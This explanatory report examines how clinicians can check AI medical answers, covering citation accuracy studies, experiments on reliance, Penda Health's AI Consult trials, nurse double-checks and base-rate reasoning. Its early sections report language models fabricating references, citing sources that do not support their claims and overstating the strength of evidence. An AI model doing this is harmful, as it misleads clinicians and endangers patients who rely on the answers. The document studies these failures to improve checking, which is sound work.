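The clinician has to check that the source exists, supports the claim and applies to this patient, and that other sources agree. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, a paper on AI health misinformation, treats the first three as separate questions and notes that displaying a citation often shows only that the source exists, and not always reliably.

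### Does the source exist?

Language models sometimes invent references. *Accuracy, Relevance, and Redundancy of ChatGPT-5.3 References in Open Fracture Management* compared 45 references from ChatGPT-5.3 with PubMed, the main index of medical papers. Only 11 fully matched their PubMed records, 19 existed but contained clear errors, and the researchers could not verify the other 15 as PubMed articles. All 45 came from a single output, so the exact rates may not hold for other questions.

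How often an AI's references can be verified depends heavily on the system. In *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias*, two reviewers traced the references that five systems gave about surgery for a birth defect. They verified all 47 from OpenEvidence, a search tool for clinicians, but found that DeepSeek had fabricated 13 of its 39. Of the 40 from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34 mentioned a guideline only in general terms, so readers have no specific document to check.

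An invented reference is easy to detect by searching for its title, but it is weak evidence that the answer is wrong. In *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, GPT-5 scored higher than the average senior resident on an orthopedic examination but fabricated or misrepresented a third of its references, for both right and wrong answers. A clinician who rejected every answer with a bad reference would therefore reject many correct ones.

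### Does the source support the claim?

An AI may cite a real source that does not support its claim. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* found that 49.34% of citations had fully correct bibliographic details. The paper treats this figure as an upper bound on the citations' reliability because it did not test whether the cited studies supported the claims.

SourceCheckup, an automated audit published in 2025, used a language model to judge whether medical answers were supported by their sources. According to *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the audit found that half or more of the answers were not fully supported.

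Zhang and colleagues ran a newer test on fourteen models. They used a language model to write 222 questions from four American guidelines on heart disease, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. Each model received the same relevant guideline sections and an instruction to attach a word-for-word quote to every clinical claim. A program checked that the quotes matched the guidelines, allowing for marked omissions and small formatting differences. A judge model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, then decided whether the quotes supported every part of the claim, given only the question, the claim and its quotes.

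The table shows five of the fourteen models. For the last column, the judge also searched the guideline sections for details missing from the quotes.

| Model | Claims with a matching quote | Claims the quotes fully support | Claims fully supported after the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
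| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

Most shortfalls came from details that the quote did not cover. For example, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a patient should hear about taking 81 mg of aspirin daily from the 12th week of pregnancy to reduce her risk of preeclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. The quote supported the dose and the purpose but not the starting week. In 40 of Claude Opus 5's 658 claims, the problem was that it overstated the strength of the evidence or recommendation, for instance by turning "should" into "must".

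The middle column therefore measures how much a clinician can confirm without opening the guideline, and the last column is closer to how often the guideline supports the claim. Its figures are probably too low for models that often left out quotes, because the search covered only claims that already had partial support. Asking models for quotes that covered every point of a claim improved most models' results.

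Small error rates per claim add up over a whole answer. Claude Opus 5 made about three claims per answer. If each had an 85% chance of full support and the failures were independent, 61% of its answers would be fully supported. Rates for whole answers, like SourceCheckup's, will therefore look worse than rates for single claims.

The setting was also favorable, since the answer to each question was in the guidelines. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested models that searched the web and wrote cited reports on general topics. Among the leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked, but a judge model rated only 39% to 77% of the claims as supported by the cited pages. The figure for GPT-5.4 was 48%. In a separate test, raising the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150 cut the share of supported claims from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and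 from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Some of the failures may be artifacts, because the program matched a citation to every uncited sentence before it in the passage, including sentences the model may not have meant it to cover.

Results also depend on how strict the judge is. In *MedAgent-R1* (2026), two physicians and GPT-5.5 agreed on 91% of 300 cited claims, but they differed over claims that needed a small medical inference, of which physicians accepted 82% and GPT-5.5 accepted 68%. For example, one source advised against a drug for patients with a kidney-function score below 30, and the claim was that a patient with a score of 72 needed no change of dose. The stricter reading is defensible here, since a drug that is unsafe below 30 could still need a lower dose at 72.

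A claim without support can also be correct. *Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination* found documentary support for 64.3% of GPT-5's judgments about the risk of bias in medical studies, and some of the unsupported judgments matched those of human reviewers. Clinicians can use source checks to find claims that need more work, but not to determine which are false.

### Does it apply, and do other sources agree?

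A guideline can support a claim that is wrong for the patient. Zhang and colleagues found that models extended recommendations to people the guideline did not cover, for example by applying one for patients with diabetes to all patients. The guideline itself may also be out of date, or the patient may have a condition the clinician never mentioned to the AI. Reading the cited passage will not reveal the last two problems.

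Some physicians rely on the reputation of the sources an AI cites. In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, doctors described checking answers against their own knowledge and gut feeling, and considering whether the references were reliable. One used Perplexity, an AI search engine, because it lists its sources. A journal's reputation can be a good reason to believe its articles, but it doesn't show that the AI reported them correctly.

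Agreement between sources is reassuring only if they rest on different evidence. Suppose one trial finds that a drug prevents strokes, and a review article, a guideline and a patient website all repeat the finding. An AI that cites all four appears to have four sources, but a flaw in the trial would make all four unreliable.

Counting copies of one trial as separate trials can greatly overstate the evidence. Suppose a trial has an 80% chance of finding a benefit if the drug works and a 20% chance if it doesn't, and the drug was equally likely to work or not beforehand. After one positive trial, the chance that it works is 80%. After four independent positive trials, it is 99.6%. A clinician who mistakes three copies for three more trials will be almost 20 percentage points too confident. To avoid this, she has to trace each source back to its data and count the trials instead of the documents.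 Even a reference list can contain repeats. The 45 references from ChatGPT-5.3 came from only 36 distinct sources.

An AI's summary can hide disagreement between trials. Suppose five trials tested the drug. Three enrolled people under 70 and found fewer strokes, while two enrolled people over 75 and found no benefit and more falls. An AI might write that trials show the drug prevents strokes and cite the first three. Each citation is real, supports the claim and rests on separate data, but the answer is misleading for a 78-year-old. Citing all five trials and reporting their average result would still hide that the results differ because of the patients' age. The clinician needs to see who took part in each of the five trials and what each found.

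### Sources and explanations

Documents can improve a decision only if people use them. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether links to sources help people judge an AI's answers and compared the links with written explanations.

Researchers first watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT, then ran a preregistered experiment with 308 American adults. Each participant answered eight difficult yes-or-no questions with help from a fictional assistant called Theta, which was right half the time. Theta's answer came alone, with an explanation, with three clickable sources, or with both. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta.

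| Theta's answer | Alone | With an explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept Theta's answer whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. People often accepted wrong answers partly because the researchers deliberately chose questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong.

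Sources alone gave the highest accuracy in the experiment, 52.6%, because Theta was wrong so often. If Theta had been right 90% of the time and people had responded in the same way, sources alone would have been the least accurate, at 69.2%, compared with 72.1% for explanations alone and 74.2% for both together.

When Theta was wrong, sources also raised participants' average confidence in their own answers from 4.9 to 5.4 on a seven-point scale, although 68% of those answers were still wrong.

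Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source. When Theta was wrong, participants who clicked were right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't click. People who click may be more careful anyway, so the sources may not explain the whole gap. Even the people who clicked were still wrong most of the time in these cases, although the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate. The poorer sources that models often cite would probably help less.

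People could have spotted some errors without opening a document. Three of Theta's twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted 70% of the wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% when it was consistent. This comparison rests on three questions, and the researchers did not assign the contradictions at random, but looking for contradictions takes little effort.

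### Evidence in the same window

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) made documents easier to open. Their 208 online participants each saw eight claims from fact-checking websites. Each claim came with an AI's verdict, its certainty as a percentage, and two evidence documents that opened in the same window. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and a third saw neither. Participants chose between using the verdict and doing more research.

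Sixty-four percent of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none. They reported using the evidence in 68% of their decisions, more than any other information. They relied on 73% of the AI's correct verdicts and 36% of its wrong ones, and explanations did not significantly change either rate. But explanations reduced reading, with 83% of the group without them opening all the evidence, compared with 55% and 57% of the two groups that had them.

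Every group had the evidence, so the experiment cannot show how much the evidence improved decisions. It shows that explanations added little once people had the evidence. It measured whether people used a verdict, not whether further research would have led them to the right answer.

Participants who trusted the AI more tended to use the evidence less. The correlation was modest (−0.29) and doesn't show whether one caused the other, but it suggests that the people most likely to accept an error are also the least likely to check for one.

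An explanation of an AI's verdict can leave out the AI's doubt, and listing disagreements between sources helps only if the AI has read them correctly. One claim in the experiment was that a windmill never generates as much energy as it takes to build. The AI called it false with only 31% certainty. The explanation of the verdict gave three reasons, all in favor of it. The explanation of uncertainty listed one passage that raised the AI's certainty and two that lowered it, but those two came from an article that quoted the claim in order to refute it, so the conflict was not real.

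### The cost of checking

People may skip checking because it takes too much effort. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (Welzel and Vincent, 2026) summarizes a cost-benefit account by Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which people rely less on an AI's recommendation when checking it takes less mental effort than solving the problem themselves. If checking takes 15 minutes and solving the problem takes 10, a clinician who doubts the answer would save time by solving the problem afresh. A clinician who doesn't have 10 minutes may accept the AI's answer unchecked. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) also notes that people may accept a model's output without checking when a task demands more time or attention than they have.

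Checking can be slow. In *Using Large Language Models to Address Contextual Questions in Systematic Reviews*, researchers spent 10 to 60 minutes per review evaluating and fact-checking models' answers to background questions, and most of the models gave no citations. *Fact-Checking Large Language Model Responses to a Health Care Prompt* presents a manual method for checking health answers, mainly as a benchmark for automated checks, and acknowledges that patients and clinicians are unlikely to use it routinely.

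The payoff also shrinks as the AI improves. If a check takes *t* minutes, the AI is wrong in a share *q* of cases and the check catches a share *k* of those errors, then

time spent per error caught = *t* ÷ (*q* · *k*)

Suppose a check takes two minutes and catches half of an AI's errors. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time, catching one error takes 80 minutes of checking on average. If it is wrong 1% of the time, catching one takes 400 minutes, or nearly seven hours. A clinician who checks a very accurate AI less often may therefore be using her time sensibly. Whether seven hours is too much depends on the harm an error could do, so a hospital might require a check on every drug dose but not on every background fact.

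Putting a quote beside each claim could reduce the time needed for checking. If reading a quote took 15 seconds and caught as many errors, the figures would fall to 10 and 50 minutes. But a quote would probably catch fewer, because the AI selects it and an exception may appear in the next sentence. Opening the guideline at the quoted passage would take a few more seconds and reveal that exception. Finding a trial that the AI never cited requires a separate search, which can take as long as answering the question without the AI.

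## Checks in routine care

Busy people skip checks that take effort, so an automatic check may work better in a clinic. Penda Health, which runs clinics in and around Nairobi, built one called AI Consult. The clinician makes the decisions and the AI looks for mistakes, which reverses the usual roles. Researchers have tested it in a randomized trial that followed patients after their visits.

### How AI Consult works

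Clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and a supervised internship, provide much of Kenya's primary care, often with no senior colleague to ask. At Penda they type their notes into an electronic record. Whenever an officer finishes a key part, such as the symptoms, the diagnosis or the prescription, the software sends everything she has written so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o, along with a summary of local guidelines. The model replies within about three seconds with a color, a reason and a suggested action:

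- **Green** means no concerns and appears as a check mark.
- **Yellow** means moderate concerns and appears as a bell, which she can open or ignore.
- **Red** means a danger to the patient and appears as a pop-up, which she has to acknowledge before continuing.

She can then change her decision or keep it. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) explain how Penda arrived at this design. An earlier version gave feedback only on request, and clinicians used it in about 60% of visits. Penda also considered running the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the officer had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back.

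In Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), clinical officer Vyonne Njeri describes a diagnosis she would have missed without AI Consult. She thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold, but a yellow alert prompted her to check his heart because it was beating fast. She heard an abnormal sound, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. AI Consult could raise the alert only because the boy's heart rate was in the record. It works from the officer's own notes, so it is not an independent check and cannot catch a problem that depends on something she did not write down.

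### The 2025 study

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. For the other half, the software logged its alerts without showing them. OpenAI paid for the study and helped analyze it.

Afterwards, 108 physicians graded the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They scored history-taking, tests, diagnosis and treatment each out of five, and counted a score of one or two as an error. From March onward, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%) than those without it.

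The study's headline total of 39,849 visits is probably a mistake. Korom and colleagues count 20,589 visits with AI Consult and 18,990 without, which makes 39,579. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) swaps two digits in the first number, giving 20,859, which produces the larger total. The error rates don't depend on this total.

The physicians' grades raise more serious doubts. When two physicians graded the same visit, they agreed on whether it contained an error only somewhat more often than chance would produce (a kappa of 0.22 to 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Random disagreement tends to hide a real difference, so it doesn't explain the improvement. A bias toward fuller notes could explain it, because the physicians saw only the records, and by the end of the study clinicians with AI Consult were writing notes about a fifth longer.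 A clinician who examined a patient properly but wrote little would be graded too harshly. This matters most for history-taking, where errors fell by 32%. Clinicians with AI Consult also prescribed the wrong medicine less often, and the bias is less of a concern there because prescriptions appear in the record either way.

Penda telephoned patients eight days after their visits, but only about 39% answered. Of those whose clinicians had AI Consult, 3.8% were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Whether patients sought help elsewhere was also a poor guide to the quality of their care. Those who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to do so (7.9% against 12.3%), perhaps because they had got the medicine they wanted.

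### The randomized trial

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested AI Consult again in 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. In this cluster-randomized trial, the researchers randomly assigned the 103 clinical officers, not individual patients, to work with or without the tool, because an officer who had it for one patient might apply what she learned to the next. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial, and OpenAI gave Penda computing credits.

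The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care, and safety problems such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants telephoned patients on days 3 and 14. Two physicians independently judged each reported event, without knowing whether the officer had used AI Consult, and a third settled disagreements they could not resolve.

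An odds ratio above 1 in the table means the outcome was more common with AI Consult. The first three rows come from expert ratings of 2,000 records.

| Outcome | Adjusted odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate diagnosis recorded | 1.74 | 1.28 to 2.36 |
| Appropriate treatment plan recorded | 1.71 | 1.25 to 2.34 |
| Comprehensive notes | 1.68 | 1.24 to 2.27 |
| Correct use of antibiotics | 0.86 | 0.48 to 1.55 |
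| Treatment failure | 0.77 | 0.55 to 1.08 |
| Hospital admission or death | 0.77 | 0.30 to 1.94 |

The officers with AI Consult clearly kept better records. Treatment failed in 102 of their 4,693 patients (2.2%) and in 94 of the other officers' 4,654 (2.0%). Those percentages make the tool look slightly harmful, but the adjusted odds ratio of 0.77 points to a benefit. University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* quotes the percentages, while Michigan Public describes the same result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures.

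The mismatch probably arose because the two groups had different mixes of patients. One clinic, Zimmerman, supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group but only 9% of those in the other group. Suppose AI Consult lowers the failure rate from 4% to 3% at a clinic with sicker patients and from 1% to 0.75% at another. If the first clinic has 1,000 patients in the AI group and 400 in the control group, and the second has the reverse, the AI group has 33 failures among 1,400 patients (2.4%) and the control group has 26 (1.9%). The AI group's overall failure rate is higher even though the tool lowered the rate at both clinics.

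Adjusting for clinic and officer corrects for this, so 0.77 is the better estimate. It corresponds to about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, but the data are compatible with anything from 13 fewer to one more.

### Why better records may not mean healthier patients

Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. Few primary care interventions have an effect that large. If AI Consult truly prevented five failures per 1,000 patients, a trial of this size would have had about a one-in-three chance of reaching statistical significance.

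The 2025 study suggests that the true effect could be smaller still. Korom and colleagues estimate that AI Consult reduces treatment errors by 12.7%, preventing one for every 13.9 visits. These figures imply that physicians found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool. Yet only about 4% of patients reported not feeling better, and only 2% in the later trial had a treatment failure. Most of the errors that physicians marked therefore caused no detectable harm within two weeks.

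If every treatment failure came from a treatment error, and AI Consult prevented harmful and harmless errors equally often, it would lower the failure rate from 2.0% to about 1.75%. Under the trial's planning assumptions, detecting a drop that small would take about 139,000 patients. Bilal Mateen, a co-author of the trial, gave Michigan Public the same number without explaining how he reached it. The trial's paper gives an estimate of more than 100,000 patients, but for rarer events such as hospital admission and death.

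Most of the patients were probably not very ill. About 60% had a fever or an infection, and Alastair Denniston, another co-author, points out in the University of Birmingham's account that many common conditions get better with little treatment. If an officer prescribes the wrong thing for a cold, the patient recovers anyway.

Other errors do harm too slowly for a 14-day trial to measure. OpenAI gives the example of a patient with tonsillitis whose blood test also showed anemia, which the officer recorded only after AI Consult pointed it out. Treating the anemia could matter a great deal over a year, but leaving it untreated would probably not cause a treatment failure within two weeks. The trial's other results give this explanation only weak support. Officers with AI Consult newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of eligible patients, compared with 5.5% for officers without it, a difference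 in the wrong direction that could be due to chance.

Earlier use of AI Consult may also have reduced the measured difference between the groups. The trial began four days after the 2025 study ended and ran in the same network, so some officers in the control group had probably already used the tool for weeks and may have learned from it.

The best-supported explanation is that most of the errors did not matter within two weeks, and the trial was too small to detect the few that did. Whether AI Consult prevents harm is still unknown. The language model costs four cents per patient, so if the benefit is as large as the trial's best estimate, preventing one treatment failure would cost about $8, before the cost of running the software and training staff. A clinic could reasonably buy AI Consult on that evidence, but it could not claim to have shown that its patients do better.

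### Two nurses and one medicine

Hospitals adopted a similar check long before AI. Many require a second nurse to confirm the patient, drug and dose before a colleague gives certain medicines. Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2019), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, found 13 studies of this practice and rated only three as good quality. One of the three linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no significant effect, and one reported only how often nurses did it. None of the 13 measured harm to patients.

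The largest randomized trial, from Australia in 1992, covered 129,234 doses on three wards for older patients. Double-checking cut errors from 2.98 to 2.12 per 1,000 doses, or one error prevented for every 1,160 doses checked. The trial relied on medical records and incident reports, which miss many errors. According to *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, the trial's researchers doubted that such a small effect mattered to patients.

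Double-checking looks more effective in simulation. Researchers planted a wrong dose, and seven of 21 pairs of nurses assigned to double-check caught it, compared with two of 22 pairs assigned to a single check. But the double-check pairs handled insulin and the single-check pairs handled a sedative, and nurses may take more care with insulin.

Nurses' practice on the ward often differs from policy. In 2016, observers followed 298 nurses at a children's hospital in Sydney as they gave 5,140 doses. Hospital policy required an independent double-check for 3,563 of these doses and barred nurses from sharing details of the medicine beforehand. A second nurse took part in nearly all of these checks, but in 3,296 cases (92.5%) one nurse told the other something about what they were checking. Only 36 checks (1.0%) were independent.

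Doses with a complete required double-check had 72 errors per 100, and those without one had 71. Most of these errors were probably minor, since the count included any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy. The comparison is imprecise because only 231 doses went without a complete check. It suggests that double-checks as nurses perform them do little to reduce errors. Almost none of the checks were independent, so the comparison cannot show whether independent checks would work.

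When policy left double-checking optional, it was associated with fewer errors. Nurses double-checked about a quarter of these doses, and the checked doses had 29 errors per 100, compared with 37 for the rest. They may have asked for help when they were unsure, which would be a good use of a colleague's time. Nurses who choose to check may also be more careful in general.

In *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers*, the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American safety organization, accepts that good studies are scarce but argues that hospitals should keep using independent checks selectively. Checking is reasonable for a few dangerous drugs but hard to defend for every dose, since checks in Sydney took the second nurse 6.4 minutes on average and added up to about 133 hours of nursing time a day across the hospital.

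Part of the problem is that hospitals usually record only that a check took place. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* notes that a signature doesn't show whether the second nurse thought independently, and lists interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse among the reasons checks lapse. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation with hospital staff, participants found or avoided six of eight planted errors and hazards but performed a median of one of the seven double-check steps.

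### Why people miss rare errors

Checking also tends to get worse with time. One reason is the prevalence effect, in which people miss a larger share of targets when the targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe demonstrated it in 2013 by slipping 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary workload of an American screening service over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 images together, half of them showing cancer, they missed 12%. Because the images were the same, the difference probably came from how often the readers expected to find cancer.

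Because of this effect, people checking an AI that is wrong once in a hundred cases would probably catch a smaller share of its errors than they would in an experiment such as Qazi and colleagues', where many errors were planted. Reviewers may therefore become less vigilant as the AI becomes more accurate.

The effect also has a benefit, because people who expect to find nothing raise fewer false alarms. Where a miss is much more serious than a false alarm, a hospital could occasionally insert cases with known errors and tell reviewers whether they caught them. Airports do something similar by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage.

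### Alerts that people ignore

Alerts are meant to draw attention to rare errors, but people respond to them less when they are frequent, which is known as alert fatigue. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Overriding is often correct, because most alerts for a rare problem are false alarms even when the alert system is accurate.

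Penda measured how often its clinicians left a serious problem uncorrected by counting visits in which the last alert was still red. At first the rate was 35% to 40%, about the same whether or not clinicians could see the alerts. Penda then had respected colleagues coach the others and told each clinician how they ranked. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with AI Consult and stayed at about 40% among the rest. Errors also fell much more after the coaching began. In the first month, diagnostic errors fell by 6% and treatment errors by 4%, and both changes could be due to chance.

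By the end of the study, the coaching's effect had begun to fade among the tenth of clinicians who left the most alerts uncorrected. Early in the study, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after AI Consult had raised several red alerts recommending oxygen. Korom and colleagues could not tell whether the clinician saw the alerts, because the pop-ups did not yet appear reliably.

In the later trial, physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The physicians judged the officer's response unjustified in 71.6% of cases, which means they found at least about 65% of the responses that did not fully follow the advice unjustified. Some officers may have had good reasons that they didn't write down. One clinician in the 2025 survey complained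 of getting red alerts for prescribing injections, even after recording that the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down.

### Relying on the other checker

When two people check the same thing, each may be less careful because the other is also checking. Suppose a nurse working alone catches 90% of wrong doses. Two such nurses checking independently would catch 99%. If each relaxes and catches only 70%, together they would catch 91%, barely more than one careful nurse, with twice the staff.

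An AI can have the same effect, particularly when it reports that all is well. Penda added the green check mark because without it, clinicians kept waiting in case an alert was coming. Physicians found a diagnostic error in 20.5% of the visits where AI Consult's last rating of the diagnosis was green, compared with 46.2% where it was red. For treatment, the figures were 33.6% and 68.1%. Errors were less common in green-rated visits, but a clinician who takes green to mean that the treatment is right will be wrong about one time in three by the physicians' standard. Neither study measured whether officers took less care because they expected AI Consult to catch their mistakes.

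### Losing the skill to check

A person who stops practicing a skill may lose it, and would then be a poorer check on the AI. The best-known evidence is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, which Budzyń and colleagues published in 2025. Four Polish centers had introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without the AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

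The study compared two periods instead of randomly assigning doctors to use the AI, so a change in the patients or in the clinics' workload could explain some or all of the fall. Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have grown used to the AI's marks and looked less carefully without them, a habit that could wear off quickly. A trial that randomly gave some doctors the AI for a year, then tested all of them without it, would distinguish between these explanations.

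AI Consult may have had the opposite effect. Among clinicians who could see its alerts, the share of visits where its first response was red in at least one category fell from 45% to 35% during the study. Among clinicians who couldn't see them, the share stayed between 45% and 50%. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that clinicians learned to avoid common mistakes. But clinicians may also have learned to write notes that satisfied the software, and nobody tested them after taking it away.

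The timing of the advice may explain the difference. AI Consult comments after the officer has made a decision, so she practices deciding before she gets a correction. The colonoscopy AI marks a growth while the doctor is still looking, so the doctor may get less practice at finding growths unaided.

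## Base rates and what forecasting research found

Clinicians are often right to override an alert for a rare problem, because false alerts can far outnumber correct ones. Suppose 1% of a hospital's patients have a disease, and an alert goes off for 90% of the patients who have it and 5% of those who don't. Among 10,000 patients, the alert goes off for 90 of the 100 who have the disease and 495 of the 9,900 who don't, so only 90 of the 585 alerts, or about 15%, are correct.

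The 1% is the base rate, and the 15% is the alarm's positive predictive value. A clinician who hears that the alarm catches 90% of cases and assumes that 90% of alarms are right will be badly overconfident.

### What a second alarm adds

Bayes's rule, which goes back to the 18th-century English clergyman Thomas Bayes, gives the positive predictive value for any base rate. It is simplest in odds:

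odds after the alarm = odds before it × (share of ill patients flagged ÷ share of healthy patients flagged)

Here the odds before the alarm are 1 to 99, and the alarm multiplies them by 0.90 ÷ 0.05 = 18. The new odds are 18 to 99, which is a probability of 15%.

If a second alarm has the same properties and errs independently, it multiplies the odds of illness by 18 again, and a patient flagged by both has a 77% chance of being ill. If it instead repeats half of the first one's false alarms, it flags 81 of the 90 ill patients and about 248 of the 495 healthy ones that the first alarm flagged, so only 25% of patients flagged by both are ill. Testing the second alarm by itself would not reveal this overlap, because it would still flag 90% of ill patients and 5% of healthy ones.

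The same two alarms give very different results at other base rates:

| Base rate | Ill, after one alarm | Ill, after two independent alarms | Ill, if the second repeats half of the false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 24% | 3% |
| 1% | 15% | 77% | 25% |
| 10% | 67% | 97% | 78% |
| 50% | 95% | 99.7% | 97% |

Shared false alarms would remove most of the second alarm's value in a clinic where 1% of patients are ill, but they would be barely noticeable in an experiment where half of the cases are positive.

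The Epic Sepsis Model flagged 33% of patients with sepsis and 17% of those without it, so an alarm less than doubles the odds that a patient has sepsis. If 5% of patients on a ward have sepsis, about 9% of the model's alarms would be correct.

### Do people ignore base rates?

In 1973 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave people short personality descriptions of men supposedly drawn at random from a group of 100 engineers and lawyers. Some participants read that the group had 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and others read the reverse. All participants estimated the probability that each man was an engineer.

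By Bayes's rule, the odds that a described man is an engineer should be 5.44 times as high in the group with more engineers. For example, if a description fits engineers twice as well as lawyers, the probability should be 82% in that group and 46% in the other. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) reports that the two sets of participants gave essentially the same answers. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people judged how much each man resembled an engineer, which doesn't depend on the number of engineers in the group. When participants had no description, they used the stated proportions, according to Simply Psychology's *Base Rate Fallacy*.

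Doctors made a similar mistake in a survey that Ward Casscells and two colleagues published in 1978. They asked 60 physicians and medical students at Harvard teaching hospitals how likely someone with a positive test result is to have a disease that affects one person in 1,000, if the test has a 5% false positive rate. The right answer is about 2%. Eleven gave that answer, and 27 said 95%.

Koehler (1996), in *The base rate fallacy reconsidered*, reviewed this literature and concluded that researchers had oversold the fallacy. He argued that people almost always use base rates to some degree, even in the engineer and lawyer problem, and that how much they use them depends on how the task presents them. For instance, people give base rates more weight when they learn them through experience. In a reply, *Throwing out the baby with the bathwater?* (1996), Thomsen and Borgida called the critique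 persuasive but somewhat overstated, and defended laboratory experiments and Bayes's rule as a standard.

Koehler is probably right that "ignore" is too strong, but giving a base rate too little weight can be nearly as harmful. A doctor who treats a 1% disease as though 10% of her patients had it would put the chance of illness after one alarm at 67% instead of 15%.

Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage, two psychologists in Germany, argued in 1995 that much of the trouble comes from percentages. They rewrote such problems as natural frequencies, which are plain counts of cases:

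> Of 1,000 patients, 10 have the disease, and the alarm goes off for 9 of them. It also goes off for about 50 of the other 990. How many of the patients with an alarm have the disease?

The answer is 9 out of 59. The reader doesn't have to combine a base rate with an error rate, because the counts already include both. In their experiments, people reached the exact answer by a sound method about half the time with counts and well under a third of the time with percentages. In a later test with 48 doctors, Hoffrage and Gigerenzer found that correct reasoning rose from 10% with percentages to 46% with counts.

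Later experiments have been less encouraging. *Why can only 24% solve Bayesian reasoning problems in natural frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) takes its figure from a meta-analysis in which about 24% of people solved the problems when given counts, compared with about 4% when given percentages. Counts help a great deal, but most people still get the answer wrong. Software that raises an alarm could do the division itself and show that about 15 in 100 such alarms are right.

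### The Good Judgment Project

Much of the best evidence on improving probability judgments comes from forecasting world politics. Between 2011 and 2015 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a research agency of the American intelligence community, ran four yearly forecasting tournaments. Teams based at five universities gave probabilities for 100 to 150 questions a year, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date. The winner was the Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers of the University of Pennsylvania.

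The project randomly assigned some of its volunteers to a training module that took less than an hour. It taught them to begin with a set of similar past cases, called a comparison class or reference class. The share of those cases that turned out a certain way is the base rate. Forecasters call starting from similar cases the outside view, and starting from the details of the case at hand the inside view. For example, someone forecasting whether a prime minister will survive a confidence vote would first find the share of such votes that earlier prime ministers survived, then adjust for the state of the current coalition.

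*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports that trained forecasters' Brier scores were 6% to 11% better than those of untrained ones. An improvement of that size would lower a score of 0.24 to between 0.21 and 0.23. The effect is modest, but it was consistent over four years and the training is cheap.

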